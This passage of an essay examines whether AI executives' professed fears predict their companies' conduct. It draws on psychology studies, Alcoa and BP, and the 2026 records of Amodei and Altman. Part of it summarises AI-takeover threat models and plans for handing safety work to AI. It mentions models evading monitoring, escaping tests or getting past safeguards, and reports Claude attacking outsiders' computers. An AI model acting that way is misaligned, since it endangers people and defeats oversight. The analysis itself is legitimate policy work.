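Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support deference, since mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed have often brought progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that loyalty, punishment and the fear of standing out already stop most people who would act alone. Those pressures are a good reason not to discourage whistleblowers further, but they are a poor description of AI start-ups, whose founders have had billions of dollars and a great deal of admiration.

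The philosopher Stuart Armstrong explains that society usually tolerates overconfident entrepreneurs because the public gains from their few successes and regulators deal with many of their harmful projects. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016), he argues that the unilateralist's curse matters most where a disaster would be rare but enormous, the rules are weak and the technology is new, and he says future AI meets all three conditions. When an ordinary start-up fails, its investors lose their money, but an AI catastrophe would harm people who never agreed to take the risk.

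### Those who declined or left

A vote among people able to build AI excludes those who lack that ability because they decided that building it was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues note that this biases the result towards going ahead. So when the heads of the leading companies agree on how fast to move, some of the people who would have voted for caution have already been excluded.

Some people who worry about AI risk have turned down chances to invest in AI companies. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in debates about AI risk, declined to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the danger. He also feared that owning a share would bias him in the company's favour. These concerns are close to what one would want in someone judging dangerous models, but they kept him from having any influence over those models.

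Others left after joining. The nuclear physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, which by then did not need him, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat had acted on a version of the replacement argument, then found that its first step was weaker than he had thought.

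Umoh applies Hirschman's distinction between voice and exit to AI, noting that people who stay and object keep their access and influence, while those who leave gain the freedom to speak publicly. Coxon left, as Geoffrey Hinton had when he quit Google in 2023 to warn about AI. But Hinton thought a pause made no sense because the research would happen in China anyway (Fortune, 2023), so leaving does not show that a person rejects the case for building AI.

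Each departure of an alarmed employee also weakens the influence of those who stay. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 researchers are alarmed, and that each year a quarter of the alarmed and 5 percent of the others leave. If nobody replaces them, the alarmed fall from 40 percent of the staff to about 25 percent in three years, even though nobody has changed their mind. At Anthropic, by contrast, Samuel Marks finds the senior staff more worried than the junior. But the people he describes have all chosen to stay, and they may be the ones who combine great worry with great confidence that the company can handle the risk.

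Amodei's group first raised their concerns with the board and then left. Unlike Hinton, they took their skills to a competitor, which gave worried researchers somewhere else to work and put more pressure on everyone to hurry.

### Remmelt Ellen's case against Anthropic's founders

Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, argues that this second effect outweighed the first. In an essay, Ellen calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" whose warnings helped them recruit people and raise money for work that sped AI up. The case begins before Anthropic existed, when Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the model behind ChatGPT. Most of Anthropic's seven founders also co-wrote the 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which showed how performance improves with model size and so encouraged other companies to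 train larger models.

Ellen disputes the founders' belief that someone else would soon have done the same. Google invented the transformer, the design behind large language models, but its executives invested little in those models until ChatGPT appeared, even though their head of AI research had urged them to after GPT-3. Ellen guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because of OpenAI. If so, the people most afraid of the technology took away much of the time that safety research would have had to catch up.

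In an interview summarised by The Decoder, Amodei said that the scaling during this period was part of the safety work. He and his colleagues had developed a way to train AI systems on human feedback so that people could control them better. It did not work on the small models of the time, so they needed bigger ones. This explains why a sincere researcher would scale up models, but it doesn't answer Ellen's complaint about publishing the methods, which competitors could then copy.

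People who replied to the essay disagreed about the facts and about what follows from them. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 said that many of the essay's claims were wrong, and that he would have quit years earlier if he had thought they were right. He keeps a list of events that would make him leave, which he wrote before he joined or as new issues arose, and has told himself not to count his pay as a reason to stay. This is an unusually careful defence against the biases that come with a job, but he still decides for himself whether Anthropic has crossed a line.

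Tallinn conceded that it was fair to criticise people who worry about AI for investing in it. But he thought Anthropic would have raised the money anyway, perhaps on better terms, and he did not think the world would clearly be better if he had refused. He is probably right about his own investment, since venture capitalists were keen to invest. The same argument is a weaker defence of the founders, because investors could replace Tallinn's money more easily than OpenAI's competitors could have replaced the team that built GPT-3.

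Another reply used the idea of a filter against Ellen, arguing that a small delay isn't worth leaving the field to people who aren't worried.

### What happens if worried people stay out

The strength of that reply depends on how many other people could build. In the example of the curse, suppose that three of the five potential founders are worried and abstain on principle. The chance that somebody builds falls from 58 percent to 29. Any builder would then be unworried, so abstaining reduces the expected harm only if an unworried builder does less than twice the damage that the average builder would have done if the three had not abstained. If 20 unworried people could build, the three abstentions lower the chance only from 98 percent to 97.

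The reply is stronger now than it was when the companies began. Few people were trying to build human-level AI in 2010, and if Ellen is right, few companies would have scaled up language models in 2019, so abstaining then might have delayed the technology by years. Today several rich companies in the United States and China are competing, so one founder's withdrawal would change much less. Whether Amodei or Altman should have started is therefore a separate question from whether either should resign now.

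An unworried founder passes every filter more easily than a worried one, having no doubts about building to overcome and no fears to explain to investors. Unworried founders often estimate the value of building even more highly than worried founders do, so the curse applies to them too. Zuckerberg controls Meta and was never in much danger of losing his job over a cautious decision. The selection effect therefore gives no reason to prefer an unworried leader as sole judge.

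The filters also select for qualities a good judge needs. Amodei expected larger models to become much more capable when most of his field did not, and his work on GPT-3 gave him direct experience of how such systems behave. A person chosen for self-doubt alone might not understand a safety report well enough to question it. But none of the four filters tests for skill at deciding what risk other people should bear, which is a different skill from predicting what a model can do.

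## How well executives' convictions predict what their companies do

A chief executive who sincerely fears AI and judges a model's risk fairly could still run a company that behaves much like its rivals. The argument's fifth premise is that conduct follows belief. Psychologists and management researchers have tested that link outside AI for decades, with mixed results.

### What people intend and what they do

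Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment or control group, strengthened the treatment group's intention to do something, and compared the two groups' behaviour. Random assignment matters because people who intend to exercise may already be fitter or have more free time than people who don't, and either difference could explain why they exercise more.

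On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had stronger intentions than about 75 percent of the control group, but exceeded only about 64 percent of it in behaviour.

Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, also reviewed research on intentions people already held. Across 422 studies, the correlation between intentions and later behaviour was 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The gap between intentions and behaviour came mainly from people who meant to act but didn't.

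These figures don't give the odds that a chief executive will hold back a dangerous model, because much of the research concerns people's own habits, such as exercise. Executives have staff to remind them of their commitments and thousands of employees to carry out their decisions, which should make it easier to act on their intentions. But intentions had less effect on behaviour after a delay of more than about eleven weeks, or when people had little control over the behaviour, according to a summary of the 2006 analysis on an archived US government health page. A leader who signed a warning in 2023 and must decide about a model in 2026 is acting about three years later, and investors and rivals limit what the leader can do.

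Someone who says that AI could kill everyone is describing a risk, not stating an intention, and Sheeran and Webb report that perceptions of risk predict behaviour less well than intentions do. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if its leaders no longer believed in safe AI is closer to an intention, though he named no test result that would trigger a stop. Sheeran and Webb note that specific goals lead to better performance than general ones.

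Publicity can make people less likely to follow through on an intention. When the intention is part of how someone wants to see themselves and other people notice it, the person may feel they have already become that kind of person and no longer need to act. This might happen to a chief executive known for being careful, though the research does not concern executives. Sheeran and Webb also found that people who track their progress are more likely to do what they intended, but many avoid checking to keep a good opinion of themselves. Psychologists call this avoidance the Ostrich Problem.

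### Chief executives' politics and their companies' conduct

Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, tested whether the personal values of 249 American chief executives showed in what their companies did. They placed each executive on a scale from conservative to liberal based on political donations made in the ten years before taking the job, rather than asking the executives about their values. They then compared these positions with ratings of the companies' corporate social responsibility, which covers matters such as the treatment of workers and the environment.

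Companies with liberal chief executives made greater advances in social responsibility, and the difference was larger when the chief executive had more power. This is the closest evidence that authority lets leaders act on their convictions, and it supports the fifth premise. But if the pattern holds for AI, final authority would make a company more careful only if its chief executive worries about catastrophic risk, and would otherwise make it less careful.

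Liberal chief executives also kept up their social responsibility efforts when profits were poor, while conservative ones cut back. In a passage published by Social Science Space (2013), the researchers called the conservatives "fair weather supporters" who saw social responsibility as something to pursue when the company could afford it. This comparison matters most for AI, because a leader's fear of catastrophe does little good if it influences decisions only when the company can easily afford caution.

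*CEO ideology as an element of the corporate opportunity structure* (2014), a later study of activism, also used donations to measure ideology. It similarly found that a chief executive's politics influenced the likelihood of activism more strongly when the chief executive had more power.

Other researchers have looked for a link between executives' politics and social responsibility and not found one. Where a link does exist, it can depend on circumstances. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019) covered 751 American chief executives and found that liberal ones did more for social responsibility, but that the effect changed under a Democratic president. Their efforts fell by 18 percent when the president shared their politics, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How the White House affects corporate social responsibility*. This may be because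 people do less about a problem when they think someone else is handling it. An AI leader worried about catastrophe might likewise do less once governments begin to regulate, even if the rules are inadequate.

None of these studies assigned chief executives to companies at random. A board that already wants a more socially responsible company may hire a liberal to run it, in which case the company would have improved under someone else too. The stakes also differ, since most social responsibility programmes cost a company far less than withholding its best product would.

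### What happened after 181 chief executives signed a pledge

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies, committing to deliver value to customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Since 1997 the association had held that companies exist mainly to serve shareholders, so the statement looked like a change of belief. Fortune (2021) reported that Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, called it "a marketing ploy with no real bite".

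Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, reasoned that if the signatories meant what they signed, their companies' documents should have changed. They examined more than 130 signatory companies listed on American stock markets. Most kept governance guidelines that put shareholders first. When shareholders formally proposed that companies put the statement into practice, no company replied that signing required it to treat stakeholders differently. The companies also continued to tie directors' pay to the share price.

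In an earlier paper, the same two legal scholars asked companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the board had not approved it. The signatures were therefore statements by chief executives, much like the 2023 sentence on extinction, and bound nobody else.

Bebchuk and Tallarita had already dismissed the statement as public relations, so they expected these results. A company can also treat its workers better without rewriting its guidelines. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024) looked at conduct instead of documents. They found no evidence that signatories had put stakeholders first before or after signing, and signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than comparable companies.

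Dammann and Lawrence (2024) found the opposite pattern in other data. Signatories had better scores for their treatment of employees, communities, human rights and the environment, and they were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The findings may differ partly because such scores depend heavily on what companies disclose about themselves, whereas regulators establish violations. Leaving Russia is stronger evidence, because it cost money and the signatories could not have planned for it in 2019. But the difference was small, and consumer-facing companies had reputational reasons both to sign and to leave.

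At best, then, the pledge was a weak predictor of conduct, which is consistent with how little the signatories gave up by signing it. Rajgopal told Columbia Business School that there is little point in commitments if nobody can hold companies to them. The donations that Chin and colleagues counted were a better guide to conduct, perhaps because the donors had spent their own money over a decade, before they became chief executives. By the same reasoning, the causes AI leaders gave time and money to before they had a company to promote should be better evidence of their priorities than a statement they sign while running one.

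### Paul O'Neill at Alcoa

When Paul O'Neill became chief executive of the aluminium producer Alcoa in 1987, he made safety his main concern. He set a goal of zero injuries at all of the company's 342 facilities in 43 countries, according to an article in MIT Sloan Management Review (2024). Alcoa's annual rate of injuries that caused a worker to miss at least a day of work fell from 1.86 per 100 workers in June 1987 to 0.14 in February 2001, just after O'Neill left to become Treasury secretary, according to *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001) in the workplace safety magazine ISHN.

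The record is impressive, but O'Neill wasn't responsible for all of the improvement. He said the American average in 1987 was 5.0, so Alcoa was already much safer than most companies when he arrived (Occupational Health & Safety's *'Zero is the Right Answer,' O'Neill Declares* (2013)). Other workplaces were also becoming safer. In a press release after he left, Alcoa gave the industry average for 2001 as 1.8 and its own rate as 0.121. The two averages may not count exactly the same injuries, but if they are comparable, Alcoa's rate fell from 37 percent of the average to about 7 percent.

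Alcoa's injury rate kept falling after O'Neill left, to 0.082 by September 2013. By then, safety was part of how the company worked and did not depend only on his conviction.

### Tony Hayward at BP

Tony Hayward became chief executive of the oil company BP in 2007, two years after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. He promised to focus on safety "like a laser", and later told Congress that safety was the first word he used whenever he spoke to a BP audience. He had won praise as a leader before the 2010 Gulf oil spill (NPR, *Before Gulf Spill, BP CEO Tony Hayward Won Praise*).

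On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and nearly five million barrels of oil spilled into the sea. The Wall Street Journal examined BP's internal documents and official investigations and found that the record did not always match chief executive Tony Hayward's reports of safety improvements. BP had kept arguing with regulators over issues that had caused trouble before he took over.

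O'Neill in 1987 and Hayward in 2007 both publicly put safety first, and nothing suggests that either was insincere. Anyone who heard them would have had trouble telling from their words which company would become safer.

### What differed between the two companies

The injuries O'Neill measured happened often enough that managers could see within months whether a change had worked. In a company of 60,000 people, a rate of 1.86 per 100 workers means about 1,100 lost-time injuries a year. The accidents also revealed wider problems. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, managers had to understand and control the manufacturing process itself to eliminate injuries.

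BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, counted injuries too, but few of them had anything to do with blowouts, so the counts revealed little about the risk of one. On the day of the disaster, executives from both companies were on the rig to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. Federal investigators later concluded that the two companies had focused on worker injuries and all but ignored the lessons of two near misses shortly before the explosion, the Los Angeles Times reported in *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). The investigators, from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2012), thought BP should have learned from Texas City to track warning signs of major accidents.

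A clean record is poor evidence that a company's risk of a rare disaster is low. If a company runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, it has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. A company with a 5 percent risk each year still has about a 60 percent chance, so its chief executive could sincerely report a decade of success.

Catastrophic risk from AI is more like the risk of an oil-well blowout than of an injury at an aluminium plant, because a company could go years without a catastrophe before its first. To learn anything sooner, its chief executive would have to track earlier events, such as models evading monitoring, breaking out of test environments or getting past safeguards. O'Neill's openness about injuries is the most useful part of his example here. According to New Equipment Digest, he displayed the names of injured employees although Alcoa's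 lawyers feared lawsuits, and he promised to pay any damages himself. Alcoa later put its injury figures online as they came in, so outsiders could see them when the company did.

Incentives differed as well. O'Neill called safety a precondition rather than a priority, because one priority can lose out to another. Hayward set out to reduce both BP's accidents and its costs, which were higher than its rivals'. A day saved on drilling shows up in that month's accounts, but a slightly higher chance of a blowout does not. Fred Bartlit, chief counsel to the presidential commission on the spill, said he had not found a single case of someone consciously choosing "dollars over safety" (RTÉ's *BP didn't put profit before safety in Gulf*). But the commission concluded that many of the decisions that raised the risk had saved the companies time and money. A chief executive who sincerely cares about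 safety can therefore preside over a series of risky decisions that nobody sees as a choice between safety and profit.

O'Neill's conviction may not have faced a hard test, because safety and profit went together at Alcoa. As managers gained control of the manufacturing process, costs fell and quality rose. The company's market value grew from $3 billion in 1986 to $27.5 billion. O'Neill took a risk, since he could not have known this when he set the safety goal. But his record does not show what he would have done if safety had required Alcoa to give up its best-selling product while competitors kept selling theirs.

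O'Neill and Hayward also differed in which safety matters reached them. Charles Duhigg wrote in *The Power of Habit* (2012) that O'Neill required the head of each business unit to tell him about any injury within 24 hours, with a plan to prevent another, and that he promoted only people who embraced the system. Courthouse News reported that Hayward told a House subcommittee he was "simply not involved in the decision-making process" before the explosion. Nobody expects the head of an oil company to approve every well, but Hayward's final authority over BP and his beliefs about safety made no difference to decisions that never reached him.

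The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling said that unwavering commitment to safety by the chief executive and the board was the critical element in making a risky industry safer. It also called for the right incentives and disciplined systems. The two cases fit that judgement, though two companies in different industries cannot show how much each part contributes. They also suggest that practical questions, such as what the company counts, who gets promoted, and how quickly a bad test result reaches the leader, should come before questions about an AI leader's sincerity.

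### What acting on the worry might achieve

O'Neill did not need a lead over other aluminium companies to make Alcoa safer. AI companies have less freedom if they believe that slowing down would let a careless rival overtake them. A chief executive willing to slow down can then do so only for about as long as the company's lead lasts, unless they are also willing to give up first place.

"Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk", a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how the risk of an AI takeover depends on how hard companies and governments try to prevent it. In Plan D, which is roughly today's world, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan A, governments agree internationally on a slowdown and enforce it. Greenblatt estimated the risk of takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and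 7 percent under Plan A, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA.

Most of what defines Plan A is beyond any company's power, so the 38-point difference doesn't measure the effect of having a worried chief executive. Plan C better represents a company run by such a person. It assumes that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals and that its leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to reduce the risk of AI takeover.

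*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft, by Greenblatt and a colleague, of what such a company should do. The company would improve its AI systems until they could take over the work of making AI safe. It would then stop making them more capable and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy and better at safety research. It would save a little of the lead so that the systems would not have to hurry once they took charge of developing their successors.

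A company six months ahead could spend perhaps five of those months in this way, while a company one month ahead could spend only a few weeks, however frightened its chief executive was. Even for the responsible company, the draft describes a takeover by misaligned AI as "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan. It also assumes that the company's leaders, though willing to make sacrifices, will lean towards proceeding and accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning.

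All of these figures are one researcher's judgement. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so they can't be checked against a record, and Greenblatt's good record of forecasting what AI can do is only indirect evidence that he can forecast takeover risk. By July 2026 he had raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A to about 19 percent, nearly three times his earlier figure, and left Plan D at about 45 percent.

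In the draft, Greenblatt and his colleague also consider a company that stops improving its AI, lets its rivals pass, and offers them whatever it learns about safety. They think this might look obviously right in hindsight. They warn that the usual objection, that rivals would not use the safety methods, may be self-serving. But they consider the option politically unrealistic inside companies, because they expect chief executives to push hard to stay ahead.

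## What Amodei and Altman did after their warnings

Amodei and Altman have both warned about AI for years while running leading AI companies, so their decisions are the most direct evidence of whether a worried chief executive pushes less hard to stay ahead.

### Three marks of a worried leader

Three marks of worry seem hard to fake, and they apply to both men in the same way:

- The leader bears a cost for safety that the company could have avoided, such as lost sales or a lost lead.
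- The leader keeps a promise after it has become expensive. Anyone can keep a promise to pause while no model is near the line.
- The leader supports outside limits when they are close to passing. Backing a law that has no chance costs nothing.

We also need to consider why a leader with no fear of catastrophe might have taken each action. A sincere leader who accepts the replacement argument could fail on all three marks. The marks still matter for final authority, because a leader who has never sacrificed anything for safety, whatever the reason, is unlikely to start when the next dangerous model is ready.

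### What each man gave up

In February 2026 Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at breaking into computer systems. It let a small group of partners use them for cyber defence, then released them to everyone in June, once stronger safeguards were in place. Amodei wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). The lead had some value but did not last. By October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

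This is the best evidence in either man's record, but it has other possible explanations. Any chief executive might hesitate to sell a hacking tool whose first victims could sue. A company short of computing power might also delay a model that is expensive to run. And by Amodei's own account Anthropic was months ahead, so it could wait without rivals selling something comparable in the meantime. Holding back a model while trailing rivals would be a greater sacrifice and therefore stronger evidence.

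Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are a smaller but ongoing sacrifice. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the filters are, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Fear of lawsuits could also explain the strict filters, though it would presumably affect those rivals too.

Also in February 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to drop limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, a label normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hours later Altman announced his own agreement with the Pentagon. He said it contained the same two limits. After critics called the wording loose, he had the terms amended and conceded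 that OpenAI had rushed the agreement.

Amodei's refusal meets the test of bearing a cost. It also meets the test of keeping a promise, because the two limits were already in Anthropic's terms. But refusing also had benefits for Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days, and many of the company's staff would have hated a surrender. Nor did Amodei refuse all military work. In June the Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. The limits concerned a government's misuse of power, so the episode is little evidence of what Amodei would do with a model that might escape control.

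Altman's clearest sacrifice was the pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he told staff the shift towards safety would involve a tradeoff but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. A chief executive who wasn't worried about catastrophic risk would also want the public's confidence.

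### One company sold shares and the other waited

Selling shares to the public gives a chief executive thousands of new owners who want revenue, and a share price that can fall with every delay. On September 12, the day Amodei published his first pacing essay, Altman ruled out a share offering in 2026. Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that he said OpenAI first had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together. Three days later, Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that the offering had moved to 2027. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering and began trading on November 19.

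Going by these decisions alone, Altman behaved more like a worried leader than Amodei did. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. In November The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. Going public would have required it to publish audited accounts, which would have drawn scrutiny. Altman denied that market conditions caused the delay, but his denial did not rule out OpenAI's own finances. The sacrifice was also limited, because he only postponed the share sale, and OpenAI still needs private investors, who want returns too.

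Amodei's decision is no easier to interpret. Training frontier models takes enormous sums, so a leader who believes in the race to the top needs the money as much as one who only wants to be rich. Anthropic's voting structure leaves public shareholders little formal power, which weakens the charge that Amodei handed the company to Wall Street. But the company still faces market pressure because employees and founders own shares whose value now changes daily. The timing of the two offerings is therefore weak evidence about either man.

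### Promises that became expensive

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready, which required no sacrifice while its models were weak. The company withdrew the promise in February 2026, the month it first had Mythos-class models and the same week that Amodei refused the Pentagon. Within a few days, he kept one expensive promise and dropped another that would have constrained his own decisions about dangerous models.

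Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's later position was to favour a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. This follows from the replacement argument, and a sincere leader could have come to believe it. It also gives up what made the promise valuable, which was that Anthropic would stop even if others did not.

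The new policy replaced the pause with a duty to argue in public that the risks are acceptable. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research. The report relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey's sample and questions could show little about the overall risk. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. These weaknesses do not show that the model was dangerous, but they also did not stop anything under the new policy, because the chief executive and one employee decide whether the argument is good enough.

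In July 2023, OpenAI, under Altman, announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that the team had struggled for computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he had an interest in how the two companies compare, but he made the complaint as he left OpenAI. In reply, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

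OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, which could amount to a very small share of its later computing. If it had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20, or 5 a year. If the company later used 200 units a year, it could keep the promise by giving the team 2.5 percent of that. People who worked on or with the team put its actual share at between 1 and 2 percent, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 profile of Altman in The New Yorker. OpenAI doesn't publish the totals, so outsiders can't tell exactly how far it fell short, but people who heard "20 percent" in 2023 would have expected far more.

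Unexpected demand for ChatGPT explains the shortfall without any bad faith. OpenAI needed its chips to serve more users than anyone had foreseen, which left too few for safety research. But the pledge was supposed to protect safety research from that competition. Asked about his shifting commitments, Altman told The New Yorker that the field changes so quickly that a leader has to change with it. Amodei's appeal to flexibility is much the same defence. Either may be right about the particular case, but a promise that its maker can revise when circumstances change offers no protection if the maker misjudges those circumstances.

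### What overseers learned

An outside check works only if the people doing it know what is happening. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman in November 2023, said in May 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. In one case described in *The Optimist*, the reporter Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Altman, he told the directors that a safety panel had approved three features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one.

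OpenAI's new board replied that a law firm's review had found the previous board did not fire Altman out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The review and Toner's account can both be true, since directors may fire someone because they no longer trust what he tells them, without believing that any product is dangerous. The loss of trust matters more for final authority than concern about a product would, because a board can reverse a chief executive's decisions only if it hears about them accurately.

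Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people and found that doubts about Altman's honesty went back well before OpenAI. Altman attributed much of the criticism to a habit of avoiding conflict, especially early in his career. Avoiding conflict is a plausible explanation for telling different people what each wants to hear, but it would not make him any safer as a sole judge, since a safety decision often requires giving someone unwelcome news.

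Anthropic has given overseers misleading information too. The company wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had attacked outsiders' computers came from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from the letter. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with internal data and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Amodei helps approve such risk reports.

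One difference between the cases favours Amodei. Toner had to ask for the documents, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and gave it the data that exposed the understatement. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could speed up other developers. Both a leader worried about catastrophe and one who only wanted to beat rivals would want to keep such details from them.

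### Laws that were close to passing

In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most powerful AI models and could revoke those licences. In May 2025, before another Senate committee, he agreed that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership. His critics think he favoured regulation until it became a nuisance. He might instead have concluded that approval would be slow and clumsy, or adjusted to a new administration that disliked regulation. No licensing law was close to passing in either year, so the change mostly shows that his 2023 proposal had committed him to little.

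State bills are a better test. OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, without endorsing it. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, Senate Bill 53, before it passed. OpenAI did not, and urged the governor to let companies comply through federal or European arrangements. Amodei says that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version, at a time when regulation was very unpopular. The law largely required the kind of safety publications that Anthropic already produced, so complying took little extra work. The political consequences were more serious, since Sacks was soon attacking the company from the White House.

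In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei argued against the proposal in The New York Times. Altman told senators that fifty different sets of state rules would be very hard to comply with. Amodei clearly did better than Altman that year at supporting outside limits.

Amodei's record is worse in 2026. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Zvi Mowshowitz called it stronger than the main federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he judged that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The draft is better evidence of Anthropic's position than a speech would be, because it was not written for the public, though it may have been an attempt at a compromise that could pass. Six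 weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued. He may have been correcting a bad draft, or he may have backed away from it because it was embarrassing.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

The most thorough public argument about Amodei's record followed the leak. On October 19, 2026, Nathan Calvin wrote that Anthropic was still not addressing the core of the criticism, and he listed nine things he thought a company afraid of its own technology would not do. Calvin is chief strategy officer of Encode AI, an advocacy group that campaigned for Senate Bill 53. He is not a partisan of OpenAI, which subpoenaed him in 2025 during its legal fight with Musk.

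Anthropic had started its own chip team, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, let Claude take the lead in 26 percent of its AI development tasks and spent heavily on computing to speed up its research. It had also withdrawn its pause commitment, and its second, weaker framework had no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. The record also includes the letter to Congress, the leaked bill and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

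Amodei answered two days later. He said the four items about speed were ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and he defended the changes to the rules. He said the remaining three could have been handled better and took responsibility for them. He then listed nine decisions of his own that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Besides Mythos, the Pentagon, the biological filters and Senate Bill 53, these included supporting limits on chip exports, refusing to sell to companies controlled from China, publishing long safety reports and giving 5 percent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

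Both lists are biased, though their length makes this easy to miss. Calvin picked bad examples and Amodei picked good ones, and neither sampled from all the company's decisions that year. Mowshowitz accepted that Amodei's examples had cost Anthropic a lot, but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had left the company no choice, in ways the public could not see. If so, those examples would be weak evidence of Amodei's convictions, since another chief executive would have done the same.

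The four items on speed matter most, and Amodei's answer to them is a weak defence. Any leading AI company would build chips and buy computing power, but the question is whether a worried leader runs the company differently, and he conceded that in these respects he did not. He has to argue that the race to the top requires these steps. The remark about second place is awkward for that argument, because in November he wrote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind.

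The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 sentence on extinction that Amodei signed, organised a harsher verdict on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the withdrawn commitment to pause. More than a thousand people had signed by November 24, according to the center's newsletter, including computer scientist Judea Pearl and psychologist Steven Pinker. Signing the statement does not imply that OpenAI or anyone else is safer. Mowshowitz had already pointed out that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough, and Amodei's list only helps compare companies.

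### The September promises in December

In September, Amodei called on the industry to pace frontier AI development, and Altman agreed within hours. Their statements gave outsiders a prediction to check. If both meant it and had the power to act on it, their companies should have been moving more slowly by December than they otherwise would have.

| | Promised in September | Position in early December |
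|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic, whatever rivals did | In place since October |
| Amodei | Limits on speed, once companies and governments coordinate | No joint limits, but Anthropic has postponed one training run |
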